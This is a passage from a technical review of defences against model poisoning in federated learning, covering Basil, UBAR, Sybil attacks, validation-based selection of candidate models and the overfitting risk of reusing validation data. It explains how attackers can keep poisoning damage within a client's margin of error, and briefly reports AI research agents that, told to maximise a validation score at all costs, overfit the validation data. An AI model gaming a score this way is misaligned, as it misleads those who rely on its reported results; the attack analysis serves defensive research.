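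### Candidates straight from other nodes

A candidate built from a group of clients is clean only if every client in the group is honest. If one third of 100 clients are malicious, a random group of three is clean only 30% of the time, while a single random client is honest 67% of the time. Several methods for networks without a server use single clients' models as candidates.

Guo and colleagues proposed one called UBAR, in which a node filters its neighbours' models twice. It first shortlists a fixed share of them, those whose parameters lie closest to its own. It then computes the loss of each shortlisted model on a random sample of its training data and keeps those that do at least as well as its own model. With R as the average of the models that pass, the node's new model is

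α × (own model) + (1 − α) × R − λ × (gradient),

where λ is the learning rate and α, set to 0.5 in the experiments, is the weight of the node's own model. If no neighbour passes the second test, the node doesn't simply keep its own model. It uses the best shortlisted one as R, which lets poison in at half weight if the whole shortlist is malicious.

UBAR needs every honest node to have a path to every other honest node that doesn't pass through an attacker. Guo and colleagues ensured this by building the honest network first and adding malicious nodes afterwards. They used 30 honest nodes, with each pair connected with probability 0.4, which makes an isolated honest node extremely unlikely. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attackers sent random parameters, parameters with their signs flipped, or models kept close to honest ones. With up to half the nodes malicious, even the worst honest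 node under UBAR performed as well as in training without attackers. Versions of Krum and the median, and two other robust rules, each failed in some of these settings.

Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021), in *Basil*, came closer to local selection as the three-part scheme uses it. Their nodes form a ring in a random order that all of them compute from the same seed, and they train one after another. Let b be the largest number of malicious nodes that the system should withstand. When its turn comes, a node:

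1. takes the latest models from the S = b + 1 nodes before it on the ring;
2. computes the loss of each on a small batch of its own training data;
3. keeps the model with the lowest loss;
4. updates that model with one step of gradient descent on the same batch;
5. sends the result to the next S nodes.

Even if all b malicious nodes come immediately before an honest node, one of that node's b + 1 candidates comes from another honest node. That candidate is clean as long as the earlier honest nodes also chose clean models. If up to d nodes may drop out, sending each model to b + d + 1 nodes still guarantees a candidate from an honest node.

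Storing and testing b + 1 models takes a lot of memory and computation when b is large, so Elkordy and colleagues also consider a smaller S. Selection then fails if S malicious nodes sit in a row. With N nodes, the chance of this is at most N × C(b, S)/C(N, S). For 100 nodes with 33 malicious, this bound is about 9% with six candidates, 0.05% with ten and 0.00004% with 15. Ten candidates from single nodes are therefore enough at this level of attack, where 15 groups of three would give 99.5% certainty for a similar amount of downloading. The bound assumes that attackers are in random positions, but the suggested seed is the number of nodes, so an attacker who can choose which devices to break into could work out the order beforehand and pick ten in a row.

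### What the convergence proof covers

Elkordy and colleagues prove that Basil approaches the best possible model if the nodes' data are IID and the loss f is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Let r be the number of honest nodes, K the number of trips around the ring and T = Kr the number of honest updates. Let L be a bound on the curvature of the loss and σ² a bound on the variance of the gradients that nodes compute from random samples. With a learning rate of 1/L, the average x̄ of the models along the way satisfies

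E[f(x̄)] − f(x*) ≤ L‖x⁰ − x*‖² / (2T) + σ²/L,

where x⁰ is the initial model and x* the best one. The first term halves when the number of updates doubles. The second never shrinks, because random samples keep disturbing the model.

The proof shows that selection reduces Basil to ordinary training by the honest nodes alone. This requires each honest node to always choose the model from the nearest honest node before it. Elkordy and colleagues justify this in two steps, both of which have gaps. In one, they argue that malicious models have a higher expected loss because they are faulty, but they assume this about the attacker without deriving it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a malicious model with a low loss on ordinary data.

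They also argue that each honest update lowers the expected loss, so the newest honest model is the best. They require a learning rate of at least 1/L, but the inequality in the proof needs the rate to be small enough. On the loss Lx²/2, for example, any rate above 2/L makes the model worse at every step. The corrected argument works for a rate of exactly 1/L while the squared length of the true gradient is at least σ². Near the optimum the squared length falls below σ², so the proof doesn't cover the last stage of training, when an older honest model may be better than a newer one.

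### Basil against UBAR

Elkordy and colleagues spread CIFAR-10 evenly over 100 nodes, 33 of them malicious, and gave each node ten candidate models. The attackers sent random parameters, flipped the signs of whole layers at random, or used the attack that stays close to honest models. Basil withstood all three attacks and reached a test accuracy up to about 16 percentage points higher than UBAR's. When the attackers sent random parameters, Basil took about 100 rounds to reach the accuracy that UBAR reached after about 500.

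Basil also learned faster than UBAR when nobody attacked, so better protection against poison doesn't explain all of this gap. A model can collect updates from dozens of honest nodes in one trip around Basil's ring, whereas in one round of UBAR each node makes a single update and exchanges models only with its neighbours. Elkordy and colleagues count a trip and a round as equal because they need the same number of gradient computations, which is reasonable for devices with little computing power. Although only one node on the ring works at a time, they found that Basil's total training time was comparable to UBAR's.

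A ring without any defence, where each node continues from the previous node's model, did slightly better than Basil when there were no attackers but collapsed when there were. Basil did slightly worse without attackers because it selects models using a small batch of data, which sometimes favours an older model over the latest one and so loses the updates made in between. This problem grew with the number of candidates, S, but with only two candidates, training failed in every trial. A longer list therefore makes it more certain that there is an honest candidate, but also makes it more likely that the wrong one is chosen by chance.

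Elkordy and colleagues also ran several rings in parallel to shorten the wait on long rings, and combined the rings' models with the same selection rule. With rings of 25 nodes and a fifth of all nodes malicious, going from one ring to 16 raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. They estimated that 16 rings took only 1.5 times as long as one.

### Short lists that contain a good answer

Basil still needs a limit on the number of attackers, and its list grows with that limit. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied how short a list can be when most of the data are malicious. In their setting, a fraction α of the data points come from the distribution of interest and an adversary chooses the rest. If α is below one half, no method can always return a single correct answer. With α = 0.1, for example, the adversary can invent nine datasets that look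 just as genuine as the real one.

When most of the data may be corrupted, a learner can still return a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is approximately right. This is called list-decodable learning. Charikar and colleagues showed that it is possible for a broad class of problems, with a list whose length depends on α, the fraction of the data that is honest, and not on the number of data points. They also showed that a small set of trusted data can then make up for the lack of an honest majority. The trusted set can be too small to learn from, as long as it is large enough to tell the few answers on the list apart.

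This is the best theoretical argument for local selection, because a client's validation set can serve as the trusted data. With that data, a defence could work even when far more than half the clients are malicious, whereas a rule that uses only the uploaded parameters can give no worst-case guarantee. The theory also shows that random groups are inefficient. With 90% malicious clients, a list of roughly ten well-constructed answers could be enough in principle, but a list of random groups of three would need about 9,000 entries to have a 99% chance of including a clean one.

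The theory doesn't transfer directly, however. Its guarantees apply to convex problems with enough honest points to determine the solution in every direction. A neural network has a non-convex loss, and five honest clients provide only five points in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. LiD-FL, a later method, adapts the idea to federated learning by having the server keep a list of global models.

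### When the server or the neighbours are dishonest

In the cases so far, the server builds the candidates as promised. A dishonest server can instead send 15 slightly different versions of one poisoned model, so a clean candidate may be missing even if every client is honest. Clients can't detect this from the list because they never see each other's uploads and can't recompute any aggregate. The server could even send an honest list to some clients and a poisoned one to others.

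In Basil and UBAR, no single party controls all the candidates, but one adversary may be able to enrol many fake participants, which is called a Sybil attack. Adding 450 fake clients to 50 honest ones makes 90% of the federation malicious without breaking into any device. Fifteen groups of three would then include one with no fake clients about 1% of the time. Elkordy and colleagues rule this attack out by assuming that nodes can't invent identities.

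*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) allows any number of fake nodes. Its defence, SybilWall, gives less weight to models that are suspiciously similar to each other. But the paper, too, assumes that every node has at least one honest neighbour, and it excludes eclipse attacks, in which an attacker surrounds a node completely. Like a client with a dishonest server, a surrounded node gets all its candidates from the adversary.

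The client's own model is the only one that neither a server nor a neighbour can replace, so SybilWall always gives a node's own model the highest weight. In local selection, the client can add the model it has just trained to the candidates. The model it adopts then scores at least as well on its validation set as the one it already had. If its own model has an F1 of 0.80 and the best candidate received has 0.35, the client keeps its own, whereas the loop in the three-part scheme would take the candidate. This adds one validation pass and no communication.

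This protects the client's validation score but doesn't guarantee a clean model. The client trained its latest model from a candidate it adopted in the previous round, and any poison it missed then may still be there. To be certain of a clean candidate, the client would have to keep a second model that it initialised itself and trained only on its own data. That model would be clean regardless of what the server or other clients did, but training it would roughly double the client's work. It would also start from different random parameters, so averaging it with other clients' models would probably produce a poor model.

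A client can always have a clean candidate by including a model trained only on its own data, but it gains nothing from the federation if it adopts that model. To benefit, it needs a clean candidate that includes what other honest clients have learned, and a dishonest server can withhold all such candidates.

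## Whether a local score can recognise a poisoned model

Even if at least one candidate on a client's list is clean, the client has to identify it using only each candidate's score on a few dozen or a few hundred labelled examples. On so small a sample, a poisoned model can outscore a clean one by chance. The calculations below treat a single round and assume that the client draws fresh validation examples at random from the inputs it cares about. Real clients reuse the same examples in every round, which makes their scores less reliable than those calculated here.

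### A guarantee for one round

Let a_j be the true accuracy of candidate j, meaning its accuracy over all the inputs the client might meet, and let â_j be its accuracy on v validation examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the probability that the two differ by e or more:

P(|â_j − a_j| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ve²).

The client scores K candidates and needs all K scores to be about right. The probability that at least one of them is off by e or more cannot exceed the sum of the K separate probabilities, which is at most 2K exp(−2ve²). This step, the union bound, holds even though the client scores every candidate on the same examples. Setting the sum equal to a small failure probability d and solving for e gives

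e = √(ln(2K/d) / (2v)).

With probability at least 1 − d, every score is then within e of the candidate's true accuracy. The best candidate's score is therefore at most e below its true accuracy. The chosen candidate scores at least as high, and its true accuracy is at most e below its score, so its true accuracy is at most 2e below the best candidate's. The table gives this margin for 15 candidates and d = 0.05, along with the standard error (the typical size of the random error) of one score at 90% accuracy.

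| Validation examples | Guaranteed margin, 2e | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (HAR client) | 0.61 | 0.051 |
| 200 (MNIST client) | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

If the best candidate is 95% accurate, the MNIST client can be sure only that the model it chooses is at least 70% accurate. The HAR client can be sure only of at least 34%, compared with 17% for guessing among the six activities. Adding candidates does little harm, since 150 of them would raise the MNIST margin only from 0.25 to 0.29. Adding validation examples helps slowly, because halving the margin takes four times as many.

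The argument doesn't depend on who produced the candidates. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of it to loss. If the measured loss of every possible model is within δ of its true loss, the model with the lowest measured loss is at most 2δ worse than the average honest client's model. A malicious model can therefore be chosen only if it is nearly as good as the honest ones on ordinary data.

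### What a client can see in practice

These margins are far too wide for typical cases. Hoeffding's inequality allows for models with 50% accuracy, whose scores vary most, and the union bound adds the candidates' error probabilities as if no two scores could be far off at once. At 90% accuracy, e is about six times the standard error. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the normal approximation, while still allowing for 15 candidates, roughly halves the margins.

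A client also doesn't need to know how accurate each candidate is, only which one is better. Two models that it tests on the same examples share most of their luck, because an example that both get right, or both get wrong, leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. If p is the share of inputs that only the first model gets right and r the share that only the second gets right, the standard error of the difference is

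√((p + r − (p − r)²) / v).

Suppose a clean candidate is right on 90% of all inputs and a poisoned one on 85%, and that on 2% of all inputs only the poisoned one is right. Then only the clean one is right on 7%, so p is 0.07 and r is 0.02. If the client tests both models on the same 200 examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.021, compared with 0.033 if it tests them on separate sets of 200.

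The next table gives the probability that the client picks the poisoned candidate when choosing between only these two, under the same assumptions and with r fixed at 0.02. Ties count as half.

| Accuracy lost to the poison | 34 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40% | 26% |
| 2 points | 33% | 12% |
| 5 points | 17% | Under 1% |
| 10 points | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 20 points | Under 1% | Practically 0 |

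An MNIST client can therefore recognise a loss of 5 points but will often miss a loss of 1 or 2. A HAR client is reasonably safe only when the loss reaches 10 to 20 points. The risk of choosing a poisoned model is higher when there are several poisoned candidates and only one clean one, since any of the poisoned ones might score highest by chance.

Most of the attacks that Mazetto and Zarpelão tested do much more damage than this. A candidate that labels every digit as 0 loses about 80 points of accuracy, which even ten validation examples would almost always reveal. Their results show that clients can reject badly damaged models, but not how well clients would do against an attacker who lowers accuracy by 2 points at a time.

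### Damage too small to see

An attacker in the three-part scheme is well placed to try this because, like every other client, it receives all the candidates in every round. It can measure how well the competing models perform, then estimate on its own data how far it can damage its group's model before that model stops looking competitive.

A moderate dose of poison does the most harm. In the two-candidate case, the expected loss per round is the damage multiplied by the probability that the client fails to notice it. For a client with 200 examples, this loss peaks at about a quarter of a point, when the poison does between 1 and 2 points of damage. For a client with 34 examples, it peaks at about 0.8 points, when the poison does about 5 points of damage. Over the 20 rounds of the HAR experiments, the loss for the smaller client would add up to about 17 points if honest training repaired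 none of the damage. Honest training would probably repair a good deal of it, but additional poisoned candidates would increase the loss.

Losses can accumulate undetected only if they spread to all the candidates. If one line of candidates stayed clean, ten losses of 1 point would leave the poisoned line 10 points behind it, a gap that an MNIST client would detect. But clients that adopt a slightly damaged candidate carry it into their own groups, so all the candidates get worse together and the differences between them stay small. Local selection compares only candidates from the same round, so it cannot detect a shared decline.

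A client or server could compare rounds instead. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients measure the global model's loss on their private data and the server averages the results. If the average is more than γ times the previous round's, the server discards the model and goes back to the last one it approved. With γ = 1.05, for example, an attacker could still raise the loss by 4.9% in every round, which compounds to 61% over ten rounds.

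An attack may succeed without raising the loss. Fang and colleagues found in 2019 that the global model's training error kept falling until convergence during their attacks, so a rule triggered by an unusual increase would not have reacted. Choosing the best of many models also helps little when the attack has affected all of them. Fang and colleagues let the server keep the global model with the lowest test error from any round, which favours the defence, but on MNIST the weaker attacker still raised the error rate from 0.06 to 0.12 with the trimmed mean and from 0.10 to 0.69 with Krum.

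Small effects add up best if they all push the same way. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that earlier attacks often cancelled out their own effects. Late in training, attackers reversed the direction of their push on more than a third of the parameters from one round to the next. The paper's attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and keeps to it. It shrinks its updates whenever the global model stops moving in the chosen directions, since this suggests that a defence is filtering them out. With one fake client for every five genuine ones, it raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, including the grouping and voting of Cao and colleagues.

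Xie and colleagues did not test local selection. The drift they produced eventually became large, so a client would have noticed it if it had a clean candidate to compare against, but not if all its candidates had drifted.

### The first rejection rules

Defences against poisoning used validation data before local selection was proposed. In 2019, Fang and colleagues tried two rules adapted from defences against poisoned training examples, one based on error rate and the other on loss. The server measures the impact of a client's model by comparing the aggregate with and without it. If the server expects c malicious clients, it removes the c models with the most harmful impact and aggregates the rest. A combined version removes any model that either rule would remove.

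The server had 100 validation images from MNIST, and 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. The table shows the error rates of a simple linear classifier for each aggregation rule, under whichever attack harmed that rule more.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Rejection by error rate | Rejection by loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
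| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

With the trimmed mean and the median, rejecting models by loss worked much better than rejecting them by error rate. This is probably because removing one model out of 100 hardly changes the aggregate, so the number of errors on 100 images usually stays the same or changes by one. The loss changes at least slightly every time, so the server can still use it to rank the models. With the median, rejecting by error rate was worse than rejecting no models, presumably because the server removed honest ones.

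Krum's failure probably has a different cause. The attack on Krum uses nearly identical malicious models. If the server leaves one out, Krum can choose another that is almost the same, so none of them appears to have much impact. Local selection avoids this problem because a client scores each complete candidate, not each contributor's effect on it. A candidate with an error rate of 0.72 would stand out on 100 images.

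### Poison that looks ordinary to the server

Many recent attacks are designed to look harmless, usually to a server that compares parameters. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack by malicious clients that never communicate with one another. Each client trains honestly, then adds a harmful shift, sized so that its model would not be an outlier. It estimates this size from how much the global model changed between past rounds. On MNIST, with 20% of clients malicious, the stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy by 12 to 81 percentage points across eight server defences, all of which examined only the clients' uploads.

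A ninth defence, FLTrust, limited the loss to 7 points on MNIST and to between 2 and 9 points across all the datasets. Its server uses a small trusted dataset to compute the direction in which the model should move, and filters out updates that point elsewhere. Coordinated attackers can also get past defences that have no trusted data. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that malicious clients directed by a central server reduced accuracy on MNIST from 93% to 9%, even though the defence tracked each client's past updates.

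These results support using validation as a defence. Updates that look ordinary in size or distance can still produce a model that fails on ordinary data, and a small validation set can usually detect losses of 12 points or more. However, the attacks were not designed to deceive a client that checks accuracy, and an attacker who expects such a check would accept a smaller effect to avoid detection.

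Trusted data do not guarantee protection. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) compared defences on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. When six of the clients used Little Is Enough, the attack that stays within the spread of honest updates, FLTrust ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Zeno, an older rule that ranks updates by how much they lower the loss on the server's data, did the same. Three other methods with a trusted dataset kept accuracy between 87% and 90%, while the paper's own new method reached only 54%. How a defence uses its data can evidently matter as much as having the data.

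The evidence on FLTrust also conflicts. Xie and colleagues found that PoisonedFL raised FLTrust's error rate by at least 16 points, while Mouri and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. The length of training may explain part of the gap, because the attack's effect accumulates over rounds. Mouri and colleagues trained for about 250 rounds on some datasets, while Xie and colleagues show MNIST runs that last for thousands.

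### Trusted data on the server

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) describes a server-side method closely related to local selection. The server measures the loss of every client's model on its trusted data and starts with the best one. It then adds the next-best models to the average one at a time, stopping when an addition fails to lower the loss. If the best model has a loss of 0.30 and the average of the best two has 0.26, the second model stays. If adding the third raises the loss to 0.28, the server uses the average of the first two. The method doesn't require knowing how many clients are malicious.

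With ten clients whose data differed moderately, eight of them flipping labels, FedGreed reached 97% accuracy on MNIST, 83% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 52% on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, it reached 98%, 89% and 64%. The median and the trimmed mean fell below 10% on all three datasets under the same attack.

When the clients' data differed strongly, much weaker attacks defeated FedGreed. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy fell to 19% when three clients added random noise, while MultiKrum, which uses no trusted data, kept 80%. A shortage of validation data is unlikely to be the cause, because the server scored the models on 5,000 images, enough to guarantee a margin of about 0.05 in accuracy with ten candidates. Kritharakis and colleagues suggest that an honest client with very one-sided data may produce a model that scores hardly better on the server's data than a malicious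 one.

The 5,000 images were half of the dataset's official test set, so the server had labelled data from the same distribution as the data used to measure success. Few real servers would have such data. Mouri and colleagues also object to storing client data on the server. This objection is weaker if the operator collects and labels its own examples, although these may differ from what the clients see. *GuardFed* (2025) mentions two further defences, FLEvaluate and Class-Balanced FL, that score client models on data the server has collected.

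Unlike server-held data, client-held data stay private, reflect what that client will use the model for, and don't have to be collected by the server. But each client has fewer images to test on. An MNIST client in the three-part scheme has a twenty-fifth as many as FedGreed's server had. Whether the server or a client scores the models, an attacker could keep the damage small enough to stay within the margin of error, but the server's margin is much narrower. Combining many clients' scores could narrow the clients' margin, but each client would then have to trust the others' reports.

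### Accuracy, F1 or loss

Accuracy is easy to interpret and the guarantee above applies to it directly, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence. Loss can reveal a poisoned candidate that assigns lower probability to the correct labels before it starts to misclassify examples, which is especially useful to a client with only 34 examples.

Loss has its own weaknesses. A single example to which a model gives a probability of one in a billion adds 20.7 to the total, or 0.10 to the average over 200 examples. One mislabelled example could therefore make a client reject the best candidate. Loss can also favour the less accurate model:

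- Model A is right 95% of the time with 99.9% confidence. On the other 5%, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is 0.35.
- Model B is right only 90% of the time, with 80% confidence. On the other 10%, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.3. Its average loss is 0.32.

The effect can be extreme for an honest model that has seen only some of the classes. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability is useless but has a loss of only 2.3. A model that recognises two digits perfectly but gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 for the other eight has a loss of 5.5. This may have contributed to FedGreed's trouble with clients whose data are very different.

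A simple remedy is to treat every probability below 0.01 as 0.01, so that no example can add more than 4.6 to the total. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to loss as well, with e multiplied by 4.6. This worst-case guarantee looks poor, but the losses of two similar models on the same examples usually differ by far less than 4.6.

Mazetto and Zarpelão use the F1-score, which depends on how the client combines the classes, but they specify this only for their overall results. If the client pools the counts, F1 is the same as accuracy. If it computes F1 for each class and averages the results, it gives rare classes as much weight as common ones and can catch damage concentrated in one class. On 200 images with 20 of each digit, a candidate that calls every 7 a 1 but is otherwise perfect has an accuracy of 0.90, the same as a candidate with 20 scattered mistakes, but its class-averaged F1 is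 0.87. On HAR, however, a client has only five or six validation records per activity. Missing one record out of five lowers that activity's F1 from 1 to 0.89, so the average is noisy. F1 is also undefined for any class the client lacks.

For small validation sets, capped loss is probably the best way to rank candidates. Checking the winner's accuracy afterwards would catch cases like model B, which makes more mistakes but has a lower loss because its confidence is better calibrated.

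### One winner or an average

The client could also average all the candidates that pass some threshold, as UBAR does. The main benefit is that the result draws on more clients' data. In the clustering experiments of Kritharakis and colleagues, which used CIFAR-10 with similar data on all ten clients, Krum reached 60% accuracy without an attack because it used one client's model per round, while averaging all ten models gave 67%. Choosing a single candidate probably loses less accuracy in local selection, where each candidate is already the average of several clients' models.

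Their own method derives its loss threshold from the data. The server measures each model's loss, splits the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss models. With half of the clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 65% under all three attacks they tried. The rule always discards a group, even if every client is honest, but this did not measurably reduce accuracy.

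Colluding attackers could exploit the split by submitting one terrible model to get a moderately poisoned one accepted. Suppose the losses are 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.60 and 9.0, and the last two models are malicious. The model with a loss of 9.0 forms the high group on its own, so the one with a loss of 0.60 joins the honest models in the low group. This attack does not work against a client that keeps only the single best model.

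Averaging candidate models dilutes poison that the score cannot detect, but doesn't remove it. If five of 15 candidates are poisoned and all 15 score equally well, a client that picks one at random has a one in three chance of taking the poison at full strength, while a client that averages them all is certain to take it at a third of the strength. Averaging is safer when damage grows more than proportionally with the shift in the parameters, as in a network that tolerates small disturbances but fails under large ones. When even a weak dose is enough for the attacker's purpose, picking one candidate at least gives each client a two in three chance of avoiding the poison.

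## Overfitting the local validation set

The one-round guarantee assumes that each client scores the candidates on fresh examples. In the experiments of Mazetto and Zarpelão, a client uses the same 200 images in all ten MNIST rounds, or the same 34 or so sensor records in all 20 HAR rounds. This can mislead the client in three ways. The winning score is partly due to luck, even in the first round. From the second round on, the candidates may descend from models that the client chose with the same examples. And if the client also trains on these examples, it will favour models that have memorised them.

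### The best of 15 noisy scores

Suppose that 15 candidate models each have a true accuracy of 90%. On a small validation set, some will score above 90% and some below. The client adopts the highest scorer, whose score is therefore too high on average. The table gives the expected excess in two cases. In the first, the models make their mistakes independently. In the second, which is more realistic, they all give the same answer on 92% of inputs, and on the remaining 8% each independently has a 50% chance of being right.

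| Expected excess of the best score | 34 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Disagreement on 8% of inputs | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |

If each model is wrong 10% of the time and mistakes are independent, there is a 35% chance that at least one model gets a perfect score on a HAR client's validation data.

This excess does no harm by itself, because the 15 models are equally good and the client loses nothing by choosing the one that scored highest by luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) separates two problems in tuning a model's settings. A gap between validation and test error is normal, but ending the search with a worse model than one already found is a real loss.

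The excess becomes harmful when a client uses the winning score as a standard for later models. If a client accepted only models that beat its best score so far, a chance score of 100% in round three would block every later candidate. The three-part scheme avoids this by resetting the best score in each round.

### Reuse over ten or twenty rounds

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover a model that depends on the examples used to score it. The candidates in round two depend on the validation images, because clients used those images to choose which models to adopt in round one. If all 150 candidates from the ten MNIST rounds had existed before anyone drew the validation images, reusing the images would have widened the guaranteed margin only slightly, because the number of candidates affects the margin only through its logarithm.

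Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that such guarantees can be restored by counting the possible outcomes of the earlier steps. If those steps can end in only M different ways, the chance of a misleading result is at most M times what it would be for a step fixed in advance. In local selection, a client's validation images affect later candidates only through the client's choices. If everything else is fixed, including the other clients' data, the random draws and the attackers' strategy, the client can meet 15 possible candidates in the first round, up to 15² in the second, and up to about 6 × 10¹¹ in total over ten rounds.

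The last row of the table uses this number as K in the earlier formula. Each margin is the most that the chosen model's true accuracy should fall below the best candidate's, with a 5% chance that the gap is larger.

| Guaranteed margin | MNIST client, 10 rounds | HAR client, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| All rounds, candidates fixed in advance | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| All rounds, candidates depend on earlier choices | 0.56 | No guarantee |

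The last row holds however the attackers adapt, provided they learn about the validation images only from the client's choices. With 15 groups of three, the roughly 20 MNIST clients in no group do better. Their choices never affect a candidate, so their validation data stay independent of the models and the middle row applies.

Ordinary training should stay far from the worst case. Suppose that an MNIST client gains 1.7 points of luck in each selection, and that averaging in a group of three passes a third of the client's luck on to the group's next candidate. If training erased none of it and the client always adopted its own group's candidate, the inherited luck would level off at 0.85 points, since (0.85 + 1.7)/3 = 0.85. The figure for a HAR client would be 1.7 points. This rough estimate suggests that reuse adds less luck than a single round of selection does.

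Much larger errors are possible when an analysis uses the same data to answer many questions. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with a random label and 10,000 features unrelated to the label. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and wasn't too small. They then built a classifier from the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set. Because the labels were random, the classifier's true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on the holdout set.

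*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an attacker could deliberately overfit the test set in a machine-learning competition. The attacker submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each answer. With n test examples, this inflates the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), although the attacker has learned nothing about the task.

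The Ladder defence publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.05, a score between 0 and 1 can improve only about 20 times, so the attacker can see few distinct sequences of feedback. The worst-case error grows in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 15 to 150 submissions multiplies this error by about 1.2, whereas an error proportional to √(k/n) would grow by a factor of 3.2.

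The Ladder protects less well against an attacker with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error below ε takes about M/ε³ examples for M accounts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping it below 0.1 would take about 1,000 examples with one account and 5,000 with five.

### What clients' choices reveal

The server can usually tell which candidate a client adopted, because the client's next upload starts from it. A choice among 15 candidates carries at most log₂ 15, or 3.9, bits of information. Ten rounds can reveal at most 39 bits about an MNIST client's validation set, whose 200 labels carry up to 664 bits. For a HAR client, 20 rounds can reveal up to 78 bits, and the labels of its 34 validation records carry only up to 88. An attacker could come near the 78-bit limit only by controlling all 15 candidates and already having the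 sensor records. A dishonest server controls the candidates, but it has simpler ways to harm clients.

A malicious client in one group learns much less. It influences one candidate and can only guess from later candidates whether anyone adopted it, which gives it at most one bit per client per round. It could use these bits for a version of the boosting attack. In the simplest case, the attacker makes ten random guesses at a set of 200 yes-or-no labels and learns whether each guess scored above 50%. A majority vote based on those answers would raise its score on the 200 examples to about 57%. Real choices are much less informative, since the candidate has to beat 14 others.

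The attacker could use the extra points to hide damage, but only from the client whose validation set it had learned about. A model tuned to one client's examples gains no points on the other clients' validation sets, so an attacker who wants to poison the whole federation would do better to keep the damage small, which requires no knowledge of any validation set.

Clients should still not publish detailed scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the feedback showed only new best overall scores, the attacker ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. The rate rose to 95% when the feedback showed the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. They also proved that when there are many ways to define the best model, even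 naming a nearly best model can leak enough information to cause the full worst-case error. A client that sticks to one scoring rule reveals less than one that switches between accuracy, loss and the F1 of particular classes.

### Scoring on training data

UBAR and Basil, the two serverless methods described earlier, score models on examples that the node also trains on. FedReview, a defence in which clients vote on one another's updates, does the same. This avoids setting data aside for validation, but it can make the comparison between models unfair.

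Suppose a client in the three-part scheme trains on its validation images, and this raises its group's candidate's score on them by 3 points. A clean candidate from another group then has to be more than 3 points better to win. An attacker in the client's own group can do 3 points of damage before the client has any reason to leave. The bias is largest in small groups, where each member has the most influence on the average.

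A UBAR node that has memorised its training data may reject honest models from its neighbours, because its own loss on that data is too low for them to match. This should be less of a problem in Basil, because each node changes a model by only one gradient step and most honest candidates have passed through the same nodes.

Memorising validation data can produce a large gap between validation and held-out results if someone aims for it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave AI research agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. A client following the normal training procedure isn't trying to inflate its score, but it can still easily avoid the problem by keeping its validation examples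 out of training.

### How much harm reuse has done in practice

Reusing a test set has usually caused far less overfitting than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Participants could see their scores on one part of the test set during the competition, while the other part decided the final ranking. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions, and any overfitting typically reduced accuracy by less than 1%. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence for the image benchmark ImageNet, where models ranked in nearly the same order on new images after years of test-set reuse.

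Automated searches show the same pattern. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), several tuning methods ran for 200 iterations, and their validation results were only slightly better than their test results. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs and found no loss from overfitting in about 60% of them, but in about 10% the search ended with a worse model than it started with. They consider small datasets the main concern.

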